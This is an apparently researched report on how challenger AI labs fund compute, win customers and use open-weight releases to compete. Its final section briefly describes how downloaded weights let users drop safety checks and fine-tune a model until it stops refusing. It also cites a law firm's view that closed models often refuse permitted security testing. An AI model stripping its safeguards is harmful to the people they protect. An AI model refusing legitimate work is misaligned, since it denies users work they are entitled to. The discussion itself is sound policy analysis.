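It would cover about nine days of Anthropic's compute spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts that spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) gives about $5 billion for the same quarter. The higher figure is more plausible, because Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute implies the company had already spent about $5.6 billion in the second quarter.

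A lab with a billion dollars can still train a good model. A training run as large as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 costs about $200 million, and one as large as its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 costs about $18 million. These figures assume that H100 chips achieve 25% of their peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Denain and Wu assume that most training achieves 15% to 35%. At 25%, the GPT-5-sized run takes about 74 million chip-hours.

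But the lab also has to pay for experiments. If it puts 12% of its research compute into final runs, as Z.AI did, $1 billion leaves about $120 million for those runs. That would pay for six models like K2.5 but not for one like GPT-5. Real costs would be higher, since reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently.

Chip rents have also been rising. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents had gone up 35% since January 2026, so the same money bought about a quarter fewer chip-hours. Rents for newer chips had more than doubled.

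### Money from a parent company

Meta and SpaceX can spend on a scale that independent challengers can't match. After the disappointing launch of its Llama 4 model, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Musk later said the company had secured another $40 billion in debt to buy chips and expand its data centres.

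As the borrowing suggests, a parent's profits are not always enough. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. A parent under that financial strain has more reason to ask what its lab contributes.

A lab's owner may also find a more profitable use for the lab's chips. SpaceX has agreed to rent chips to Anthropic in a deal worth up to $120.5 billion that runs into 2029. Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver all the capacity in December 2026. Once it does, the rent will be about $3.1 billion a month. SpaceX cannot use those chips for Grok while Anthropic is renting them. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. SpaceX could then take the chips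 back for its own lab, but it would lose the rent.

### Venture capital for labs without products

Research startups offer investors a team and an idea. Mirendil launched in June 2026 with 20 researchers and engineers from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It wants AI agents to do most of the hands-on work of AI research. It raised $200 million at launch and another $1 billion in November (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). It has not disclosed any revenue.

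Flapping Airplanes, which has a couple of dozen staff and no product, also raised $1 billion, at four times its January valuation. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) cites one count of more than 40 such labs that had raised over $40 billion since 2024. By a narrower count, 29 labs had raised $23 billion. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, has started a lab called Discovery Loop.

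Venture investors profit when someone later pays more for their shares, so they can wait for revenue. But the startup needs something to show before it asks for more money. On 21 October Mirendil announced that one researcher working with AI agents had trained a model from scratch in three and a half months, for less than $10 million in compute, including the experiments. Four weeks later it announced its $1 billion funding round. Rojas thinks much of the public case for the investment rests on that one result. But there were reports of talks in September, so the result did not start the deal.

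Famous founders may be able to resist this pressure. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has released no research or product since it began in 2024, but investors have kept funding it. Thinking Machines Lab chose to sell products early, and its run-rate revenue had reportedly passed $100 million by September 2026.

A lab with patient investors can spend years on work that no customer would pay for. That work could include safety research, but it could equally be a risky attempt to make models more capable, so patient funding does not push a lab towards safety.

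Newcomer reported in October that startups increasingly sell shares at more than one valuation in the same deal, partly to look successful. The headline valuation can then be higher than the one some investors bought at.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Nvidia has invested in Mirendil, Flapping Airplanes and Safe Superintelligence. Google has also invested in Mirendil and supplies it with cloud computing. Some of this money is likely to return to the investors as payment for chips or computing time, so they can gain from a deal even if the startup's shares never pay off.

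The same suppliers back the leaders. Nvidia and Amazon joined OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026, according to Deutscher. In November, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought shares in Anthropic through a private sale worth $26 billion, according to The Korea Times. Nvidia benefits when AI companies buy more chips, whichever company wins.

Google's position is more awkward for a startup because Google also has its own frontier lab. It could learn how much compute Mirendil uses and, in a shortage, decide whether to serve Mirendil, Anthropic or its own researchers first. No public evidence shows that Google has used this power against Mirendil, but shortages are a real possibility. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the world's capacity to run AI models was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold.

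Mirendil also depends on the leaders' models. Its research platform runs Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems alongside its own and open-source ones. If either company raised its prices or changed its terms of use, Mirendil's research could slow.

Anthropic has a similar problem on a larger scale, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it. But it can spread its work across four kinds of chip and many suppliers, and it has given its strategic partners very little voting power. A startup with one main cloud supplier has less room to bargain.

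### Governments and stock markets

Governments that fund AI labs often want a national supplier so they don't have to rely on American or Chinese companies. The United Arab Emirates supports the Institute of Foundation Models through its AI university in Abu Dhabi, and France's state investment bank holds a stake in Mistral. These governments can accept a slower financial return than a venture fund can, but they may expect the lab to serve national goals.

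They may also have to be its customers. Mistral and Reflection AI both present their models as safer than Chinese ones for anyone worried about depending on another country. Investors told Newcomer that few of their companies cared where an open model came from, and that the exceptions handle sensitive trade or government data.

Stock markets have provided some of the largest sums. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November share sale, which left it with about $230 billion in cash, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Its cash is about 230 times the size of Mirendil's round. Anthropic has indicated that it probably won't need to sell more shares for the foreseeable future, while a startup may have to raise money again within a year or two.

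Public shareholders usually expect profits, and Anthropic has tried to limit their influence. Its seven founders, by majority vote, control 50.1% of the voting power on key matters, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, promised on the day of the listing that it would not give in to business pressure. The pressure from its compute contracts will be harder to resist than the pressure from shareholders. Its five largest compute deals will cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic can leave most of its big contracts only if the supplier fails to meet its obligations, so it has to keep increasing its sales.

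### How export controls limit Chinese challengers

Chinese labs can raise money more easily than they can buy chips. In October 2026 DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion in a round led by the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. At that month's American prices, $12 billion would rent about 500,000 H100s for a year. But Nvidia cannot legally sell its most capable chips in China, as The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* notes.

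The US government licensed sales of an older chip, the H200, to Chinese buyers. By spring 2026 Nvidia had orders but had not shipped any of the chips. Tom's Hardware blamed conflicting rules. The US required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, while the Chinese government told companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad.

Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the compute at one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on the buildings in satellite images to work out how much power the chips inside could draw. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were there: about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

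A 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, so the Horinger site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much compute. Renting as much compute as Horinger has would cost about $1.9 billion a year at the American price, which an American startup could cover by raising two rounds like Mirendil's.

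Huawei's total sales support the same conclusion as the comparison of two sites, which could mislead because a lab can use several. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s. That is 40% of the computing power OpenAI alone was using three months earlier, although it excludes Huawei's 910B chips and all Chinese-held Nvidia chips.

Huawei's output depends on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 but 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories make more of it. It also expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplying the two 2028 ratios gives Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's output that year. Huawei said in September that it could not meet demand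 even within China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

The shortage affects training most. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but TechNode (2026) reported that the company meant to use them to answer users' requests and had no plans to train on them. Chinese labs still rely largely on Nvidia chips for training, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Huawei's chips may help training indirectly, by freeing Nvidia chips that would otherwise serve users.

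### Hiring raids and acquisitions

A richer company can hire a challenger's researchers or buy the challenger. It can also hire a startup's leaders and license its technology without buying the company. Microsoft did this in March 2024, when it hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a lab that trained its own chatbot models. Inflection survived but stopped competing at the frontier. Nvidia made a similar deal with the chip designer Groq, and Newcomer reported in October 2026 that a new lawsuit over it might discourage similar deals.

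Governments can also reverse acquisitions. Chinese regulators made Meta undo its purchase of Manus, a Singapore company that makes AI agents. The founders bought Manus back and raised more than $500 million.

Some challengers give up their independence to get more resources. xAI gained access to SpaceX's money and data when it joined the company. SpaceX then agreed to buy Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, for $60 billion. Axios credited such spending with helping Musk's lab become competitive again in August.

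Researchers also leave large labs to start new ones. Mirendil's chief executive co-led a team at Google DeepMind, and its technology chief built the first version of Anthropic's internal research platform. A lab of 20 people can be worth billions because a few of them have this kind of experience, but it could lose much of that value if two or three of those few left. Its founders therefore have reason to keep their researchers excited about the work, and perhaps to avoid delays that would give them time to consider other offers.

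A challenger can also stop training its own models. The data software company Databricks released an open-weight model in 2024. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told Newcomer that by then he was ready to move on from such expensive work because the model went out of date so quickly. Databricks could return to its main business, but a research startup with nothing else to sell has to raise more money, find a buyer or close.

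## How challengers win users

Many of the customers a challenger wants already use a leader's product and have reasons to stay with it. But trying another model is usually cheap, and many businesses pay several labs at once, so a challenger can start by winning part of a customer's work.

### What keeps customers with a leader

People often stay with a familiar assistant out of habit. Webster (*The Battle for AI Isn't About Models. It's About Habits*, 2026) compares this with how shoppers came to buy most things from Amazon while still visiting other shops. Awan, Munaf and Noor (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026) asked active users in late 2025 to rate assistants from one to five. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher than people who came to it from a competitor did. Habit may explain the difference, but people who have left one assistant may also be harder to please.

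Switching providers also takes work. A customer may have to move saved conversations and files, and a business has to consider security, administrative controls and staff training, according to Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*. Many companies also require a new supplier to pass a security and legal review before employees can use it. Anthropic can avoid some of that delay because it sells Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, which many companies have already approved.

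Google can connect its assistant to products people use every day. In January 2026 it began linking Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search, according to *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026). A rival has to persuade people to install its app and connect it to their accounts, while Google can offer Gemini to someone who is already reading email.

Contracts seem to do less to keep customers from switching. Businesses have told Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate card and bill payment company Ramp, that they usually have more bargaining power than the labs. Kharazian wrote in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* that few contracts assume unusually high spending, and that the labs offer discounts on those that do.

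### What makes switching easier

Businesses usually connect their software to a model through an application programming interface (API), a standard way to send requests and receive answers. Aggregators such as OpenRouter offer hundreds of models through a single API. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that this makes switching between models easier and increases competition.

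Routing services also choose the model. Ramp launched one in August (Ramp, 2026). The developer sets a minimum quality, and the service sends each request to the cheapest model that meets it, switching to another model if a provider fails. A challenger can win the easy requests this way even if the customer still sends the hard ones to Claude.

People disagree about how much work it takes to switch models. In Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Kharazian described the cost of moving between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as minimal. But Arize's *What we learned testing 7 models under the same agent harness* warns that model swaps behave "more like product migrations". Ramp sells routing and Arize sells tools for testing AI applications, so each has a commercial interest in its answer. Both can be right about different customers. A programmer can simply open another coding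 tool, while a company that has built a customer-service agent around one model has to retest the agent with the new one.

Paying AI customers often leave. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used US card payments up to April 2026 and found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI kept only 20% to 45% of their paying customers from one year to the next. Switching rose around major model releases. The researchers also estimated that a 10% price rise cuts demand by 46%, according to UA.News' *Гарвард*. PNC Bank, by contrast, found subscriptions "getting stickier", according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. The findings are compatible, because retention can improve and still be below half.

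Challengers have also been able to grow without taking customers from rivals. A study of app-store data on seven assistants, summarised by the University of Maryland, found that major launches up to December 2025 tended to coincide with growth in the whole category. This may be ending among businesses. In October 2026, Kharazian thought adoption was near its peak and growth would have to come from customers who already pay.

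Business customers increasingly use more than one lab. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian reports that 16% of businesses on Ramp paid both OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. In October, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both. Part of the increase may come from a change Ramp made to its method in June.

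Second suppliers may not earn much, though. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models put more than 90% of their usage on one. Egan and colleagues report that paying for several services has become less common among consumers as the products have grown more alike.

### Who uses and pays for which models

No dataset covers the whole market. Ramp has payment records from more than 70,000 US businesses, but its adoption shares measure how many firms pay a lab, not how much they pay, as The Decoder notes in *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. This matters because 1% of businesses account for 80% of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

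Ramp also has ties to the companies it measures. Besides selling a routing service, Ramp (2026) partners with Meta to encourage small businesses to use AI. It shares many investors with Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026).

Egan and colleagues' card data leave out free users and corporate accounts. A second set of card records, from the data company Consumer Edge, shows similar results for the two largest labs. OpenAI had about five times as many paid accounts as Anthropic in March 2026, according to The New Consumer's *Focus on AI* (2026).

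Vercel, a cloud company that routes developers' requests to AI models, found that open-weight models handled 56% of tokens but accounted for only 14% of spending (Cawley, 2026, *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed*). These figures imply that closed models cost about eight times as much per token.

| Source and date | What it counts | Shares | Producer's interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, October 2026 | US businesses paying each lab | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3%, Mistral under 1% (September) | Sells routing, works with Meta, shares investors with Anthropic |
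| Egan and colleagues, April 2026 | US consumers paying by card | OpenAI 2.4%, Anthropic 0.5%, any of four large providers 2.9% | Two authors advise Fiserv, the payments company that supplied the data; one is also its paid consultant |
| Vercel, in Cawley, September 2026 | Developers' routed tokens and spending | Open-weight models 56% of tokens, 14% of spending | Sells routing |
| Demirer and colleagues, 2025 | Tokens routed through OpenRouter | Open models consistently under 30% | Three of the four authors work at Microsoft or Amazon, which invest in labs and sell their models |
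| Awan and colleagues, late 2025 | Survey respondents who had used each assistant in the past six months | ChatGPT 66.7%, Gemini 47.7%, Claude 24.9%, DeepSeek 24.5%, Grok 14.8%, Mistral 12.7% | Independent researchers; respondents mostly from technology forums |

OpenAI leads among consumers and Anthropic among businesses. Challengers do better when measured by use than by spending. Almost as many survey respondents had tried DeepSeek as Claude, and open models handled most of Vercel's traffic but accounted for a small part of the spending.

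A trailing lab can win paying customers quickly. In October 2025, 16.6% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). A year later, Anthropic's share had nearly tripled, while OpenAI's was the same.

Customers can move quickly to new models without changing labs. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that by November 2026 most of Vercel's traffic ran on models less than two months old. But many customers may have just upgraded to a newer model from the same lab. Demirer and colleagues found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet family mainly took demand from older Sonnet models.

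### Competing on price

Meta sells one of the cheapest capable models, Muse Ember. It scores eight points lower than Muse Wonder on the Artificial Analysis index but costs about a fiftieth as much per task ($0.14 against $6.95), according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta*. It also takes about 4 minutes per task instead of 18.

Meta undercuts some rivals on price. In September, its Muse Spark 1.3 cost $0.55 per task, compared with $0.95 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.94 for Grok 4.6 at similar scores, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Chinese labs charge even less for some models. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens in August, according to Willison (2026). Meta charged $1.25 and $4.25 for Muse Spark.

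Prices have also been falling across the market. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the average price businesses on Ramp paid for tokens fell 41% between March and September, and another 21% in the month to early November. A challenger that competes on price has to keep cutting its prices, which is easier for Meta than for a startup without a rich parent company.

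So far, businesses have mostly used cheap models alongside the leaders' models. In June 2026, 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI used platforms that serve open models, and 96.4% of those also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Their median AI spending per employee was 23 times that of the typical business that paid for AI.

Few businesses insist on the best model. In its first month, Claude Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis*. Most of the demand went to Anthropic's cheaper models, so a leader can lose sales of its best model without losing the customer. However, the leaders' stronger models (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) still accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than the month before.

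### When a discount makes up for more failures

A cheaper model saves money only if its discount exceeds the cost of its extra failures. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, tested models on 100 legal tasks and counted a task as passed only if the work met every requirement. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed 11 tasks and Claude Opus passed 14, according to Tunguz's *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure*. The 100 tasks cost $954 with Opus and $84 with a version of Kimi that Harvey had trained further.

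Suppose the original Kimi also costs $84, and a lawyer checks every result and redoes each failed task. Kimi saves $870 but leaves three more tasks to redo, so it is cheaper overall if redoing a task costs less than $290.

The discount a customer needs depends on what it costs to redo a failed task. If redoing a task costs $100, Kimi's three extra failures cost $300, so Kimi has to be at least 31% cheaper than Opus. If it costs more than $318, no discount is large enough, because the extra failures cost more than the whole Opus bill. An hour or two of a lawyer's time can cost that much, so even Kimi's 91% discount might not be enough. For work that is cheap to redo, such as sorting emails, a much smaller discount would be enough.

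A difference of three tasks in 100 could also be chance, so a real buyer would want a larger test.

### Specialised models

Further training can remove the trade-off between cost and performance. Harvey trained Kimi on examples of legal work, and in the company's own test the trained model passed 15 tasks, one more than Opus, at about one-eleventh of the cost. Cursor, the coding company that SpaceX has agreed to buy, turned Kimi K2.5 into its own programming model, Composer. Both companies could do this because Moonshot releases Kimi's weights.

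Specialist developers can also grow quickly. TypeSafe AI sells Jev, an efficient model for specific business uses. Jev gained a percentage point of adoption among businesses on Ramp within a month, according to Ramp's *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*. That is more than Mistral's total share in September.

Different jobs also need different levels of capability. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers choose models close to the frontier, while much less capable ones dominate translation and role-play. Customer service may be another opening for challengers. Kharazian expects this work to suit cheaper, faster models, and its share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October.

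### Existing audiences and acquired products

A challenger with a popular app can offer its assistant to people who weren't looking for one. Meta made Muse Spark free in its Meta AI app and planned to add it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta doesn't need to charge for the assistant if it keeps people using apps that earn money from advertising. Free use doesn't appear in payment records, so they can't be used to measure how well this works.

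SpaceXAI sells Grok partly through subscriptions to X. Rolfes estimates that X brought in most of the lab's revenue in February 2026. Some subscribers would have paid for X without Grok, so total revenue overstates demand for Grok.

Purchases by businesses on Ramp are better evidence of demand, since these businesses choose to pay for SpaceXAI's products. The share of Ramp businesses paying for them rose from 4% in July to 6.3% in October. Kharazian attributed the increase to Grok's progress in coding and a popular agent called Grokbot, and compared it with Anthropic's earlier rise.

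Buying Cursor would bring SpaceX closer to the customers who spend the most. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. As Cursor's owner, SpaceX could make Grok the default model and learn what programmers need. But programmers can change tools easily, so SpaceX would risk losing those who prefer Claude if it pushed Grok on them.

### Selling national control

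Some challengers offer customers control over their data and models. A government or company can run the model on its own machines, under its own laws, without depending on a foreign supplier. Mistral in France, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Cohere in Canada all offer versions of this. In one week of October 2026, Mistral announced Large 4, Aleph Alpha announced Kolibri and the American company Reflection announced Beam. According to Newcomer, all three pitched their open models as the choice for anyone worried about sovereignty.

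Few startups seemed worried about using Chinese models, apart from those with sensitive data. Investors told Newcomer that the others would prefer a Western model in theory, but many would gladly use a Chinese one hosted by an American company. American hosting lets them keep their data away from the Chinese developer, which removes one of the main reasons to buy a Western model. The new Western models also trailed the Chinese ones in overall capability.

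This is consistent with Ramp's records, which show that fewer than 1% of US businesses paid Mistral in September and that demand was low even among multinational firms with a European presence. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 12.7% of respondents had used Mistral, but trying an assistant is much easier than making its developer a company's supplier.

These are mostly tests of American demand, and the investors were talking about startups. European governments and regulated companies have more reason to want local control, and their purchases could support Mistral or Aleph Alpha even if startups never do. The risk of relying on American models became clear in 2026, when the US government briefly blocked the release of Claude Fable 5. A European ministry that relied on Claude would have had to wait for the US government to lift the block, but it could have kept running an open model on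 its own computers.

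## Releasing model weights as a way to compete

Moonshot, DeepSeek, Mistral and Reflection AI release the weights of models that were expensive to train, so other people can run those models without paying the labs. This can still make business sense, because a challenger usually has few sales to lose and may earn more from something else.

### What a lab gains by giving a model away

Models spread quickly when their weights are free. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that by January 2026, developers had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and had built 113,000 variations on them. Alibaba can learn from that work without paying for it.

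Open weights also appeal to customers who fear losing access to a closed model. Ng (2026), in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, expected that fear to spread after the US government blocked Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic limited its use for building rival models.

Releasing weights also puts pressure on the leaders' prices. Many companies can host the same open model, and competition between them pushes its price towards the cost of running it. In August OpenAI was cutting the prices of two GPT-5.6 models by 80% and 20%, and Anthropic had dropped a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. The Business Times' *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* attributes these changes to Chinese competition, though running costs were falling anyway.

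The leaders have kept most of the money so far. *中国大模型，不想只卖API了* (李, 2026) cites a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures in which open models' share of the tokens businesses used rose from 11% to 19%, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Those figures imply that the average open-model token went from about half the price of a closed-model token to less than a fifth.

Cheap models are most valuable to companies that sell something people use with them. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the model. Meta earns its money from advertising, and it doesn't have to pay to serve requests that run on users' own computers. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that developers who run small Qwen models themselves also need cloud computing for larger jobs. Alibaba's cloud revenue from AI products has grown fast, but demand for AI computing has risen everywhere, so it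 is hard to tell how much of that growth came from open weights.

### Why a release costs a challenger less

Suppose a leader sells $10 billion of access to its models a year and a challenger sells $200 million. If either firm released the weights of its best model, it would lose 40% of those sales as customers ran the model themselves or found a cheaper host, but it would gain $300 million in other business.

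| | Leader | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Model sales before release | $10bn | $200m |
| Sales lost | $4bn | $80m |
| Other business gained | $300m | $300m |
| Net effect of release | −$3.7bn | +$220m |

With these invented numbers, a firm gains by releasing its weights if its model sales are below $750 million. A challenger that grew past that point would do better to keep its next model closed.

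The share of sales lost can be much higher than 40%. 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, reports Epoch AI's findings on GLM-5.3 Flash, which Z.AI released on 26 August 2026 and also sold through the aggregator OpenRouter. A day later, 12 other companies were selling the model there. By 15 September there were 26, and eight of them charged less than Z.AI. Z.AI's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%, and its daily volume fell by 70% even though total use of the model grew. OpenRouter's customers can change hosts unusually easily, so this is probably close to the worst case. But Epoch AI also estimated that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

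A lab that is short of chips has less to lose by releasing its model weights. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot loses no revenue when a customer it can't serve goes to another host.

Moonshot has also found ways to keep some of the revenue from K3. It launched the model in mid-July and released the weights on 27 July, so for about ten days it was the only seller. Its licence requires companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from hosting K3, according to Asianet Newsable's *Kimi K3 Operator Moonshot Reportedly Files For Hong Kong IPO*. It may struggle to enforce these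 terms, since it is legally unsettled whether model weights can be copyrighted.

### Meta's changes of course

Meta launched its open-weight Llama models in February 2023. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg used the same reasoning as the payoff example, arguing that Meta could release Llama without hurting its revenue because it did not sell access to models. By July 2025 he was saying that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, according to Fortune (2025). That December, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Meta was working on a model that customers would pay to use, and that the model might be closed.

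Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 and version 1.2 on 5 August, both with closed weights. Five days later it released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2. In *Meta Reopens Its Models*, the analyst Patience (2026) thought the change was so fast that it looked like a reaction to events. Patience also thought Meta gave up little by releasing Glimmer, because it was never going to sell much access to a model of that size. Meta mainly gave up information, because it can learn from the requests people send to its own service but can't see what they send when they run the model elsewhere.

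On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, which it called the most powerful open-weight model from an American company, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*. Meta did not release the weights of its stronger model, Muse Wonder, at the same time.

Meta stopped releasing its weights when it hoped to charge for a model, and released some again after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. That fits the payoff example, but Meta had political reasons too. Nolan (2026) suggested in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* that open models would give Meta an argument for government support. They also let Meta present itself as the American alternative to DeepSeek and Moonshot.

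### Do labs stop releasing weights as they catch up?

Reflection has almost no model revenue to protect. It released the weights of Beam 1.0 on 16 October under a licence that allows commercial use. Beam scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, which put it tenth among open models. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates that Reflection spends about $150 million a month on rented compute. Its median forecast for Reflection's revenue is only $60 million a year by the end of 2027. Reflection has agreements with the US Department of Energy and the Pentagon, but none has a published price.

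Mistral has more to lose, since its run-rate revenue had reached roughly $312 million two and a half years into its growth, according to FutureSearch. But it also released the weights of its new flagship, Large 4, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Customers who want to run a model on their own machines can still pay Mistral for help.

Alibaba, by contrast, withheld the weights of its flagship Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and has kept its best models closed since then, while continuing to release smaller ones. It also withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Alibaba can sell the model on its own cloud, and it wants $100 billion a year in cloud revenue within five years. If it released the weights, Amazon and Google could host Qwen4-Max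 too.

Moonshot is the clearest exception to the idea that labs close their models as they get close to the leaders. It released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). In Moonshot's own tests, the model scored 65.7% on a benchmark of work in a computer terminal, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra. In a comparison based on real users' tasks, it ranked only 13th overall but first among open models (IT之家, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Moonshot and DeepSeek each had a run-rate of about $1 billion in September, above the break-even point in the example, so they either lose fewer sales than the example assumes or gain more.

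Leaders release weights as well, though OpenAI and Google have kept their best models closed. OpenAI published two open models called gpt-oss in August 2025, its first since GPT-2, according to Fortune (2025). Google has a family of open models called Gemma. A leader loses little by releasing a small model when rivals already give away something similar, and doing so may keep some developers from turning to Qwen or Kimi.

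A lab's ability to sell its best model itself is therefore a better guide to whether it will release the weights than its closeness to the frontier. Alibaba can sell its best model, and Meta hoped to. Moonshot lacks the chips to serve everyone who wants K3. If it raised the money to buy enough compute, it too would have reason to keep a future model closed.

Governments may also decide for labs whether to release their model weights. Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to advanced Chinese models, according to The Business Times.

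### What changes once the weights are public

A company that hosts its own model can try to stop misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, checking conversations with separate software and banning customers who break the rules. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the checks or bans and train it further until it stops refusing. The developer cannot recall the copies, even if somebody later discovers a serious danger.

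A developer can instead try to keep the dangerous skill out of the model. Moonshot removed data about hacking from K3.1 Pro's training and said it did not want to release weights that advanced the frontier of cyber capability. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Removing the data is probably harder to undo than a trained refusal, because an attacker has to teach the model the skill instead of just unlocking it. But the safer K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than K3. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so Moonshot's restraint did little to limit the hacking ability people could get from other developers' models.

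Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people could modify it, and said the model had passed its release criteria. A model's size also offers some protection. K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, far more than an ordinary computer can run. That would stop a casual user, but a well-funded criminal group could rent the hardware.

Open weights also have safety benefits. Outside researchers can examine a model's internal workings, repeat a test on the same version and look for flaws the developer missed. A law firm or hospital can use the model without sending confidential files to anyone. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) points out that closed models often refuse legitimate security work, such as testing a client's systems with permission. The firm thinks running open weights locally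 is currently the only reliable way to do this work.

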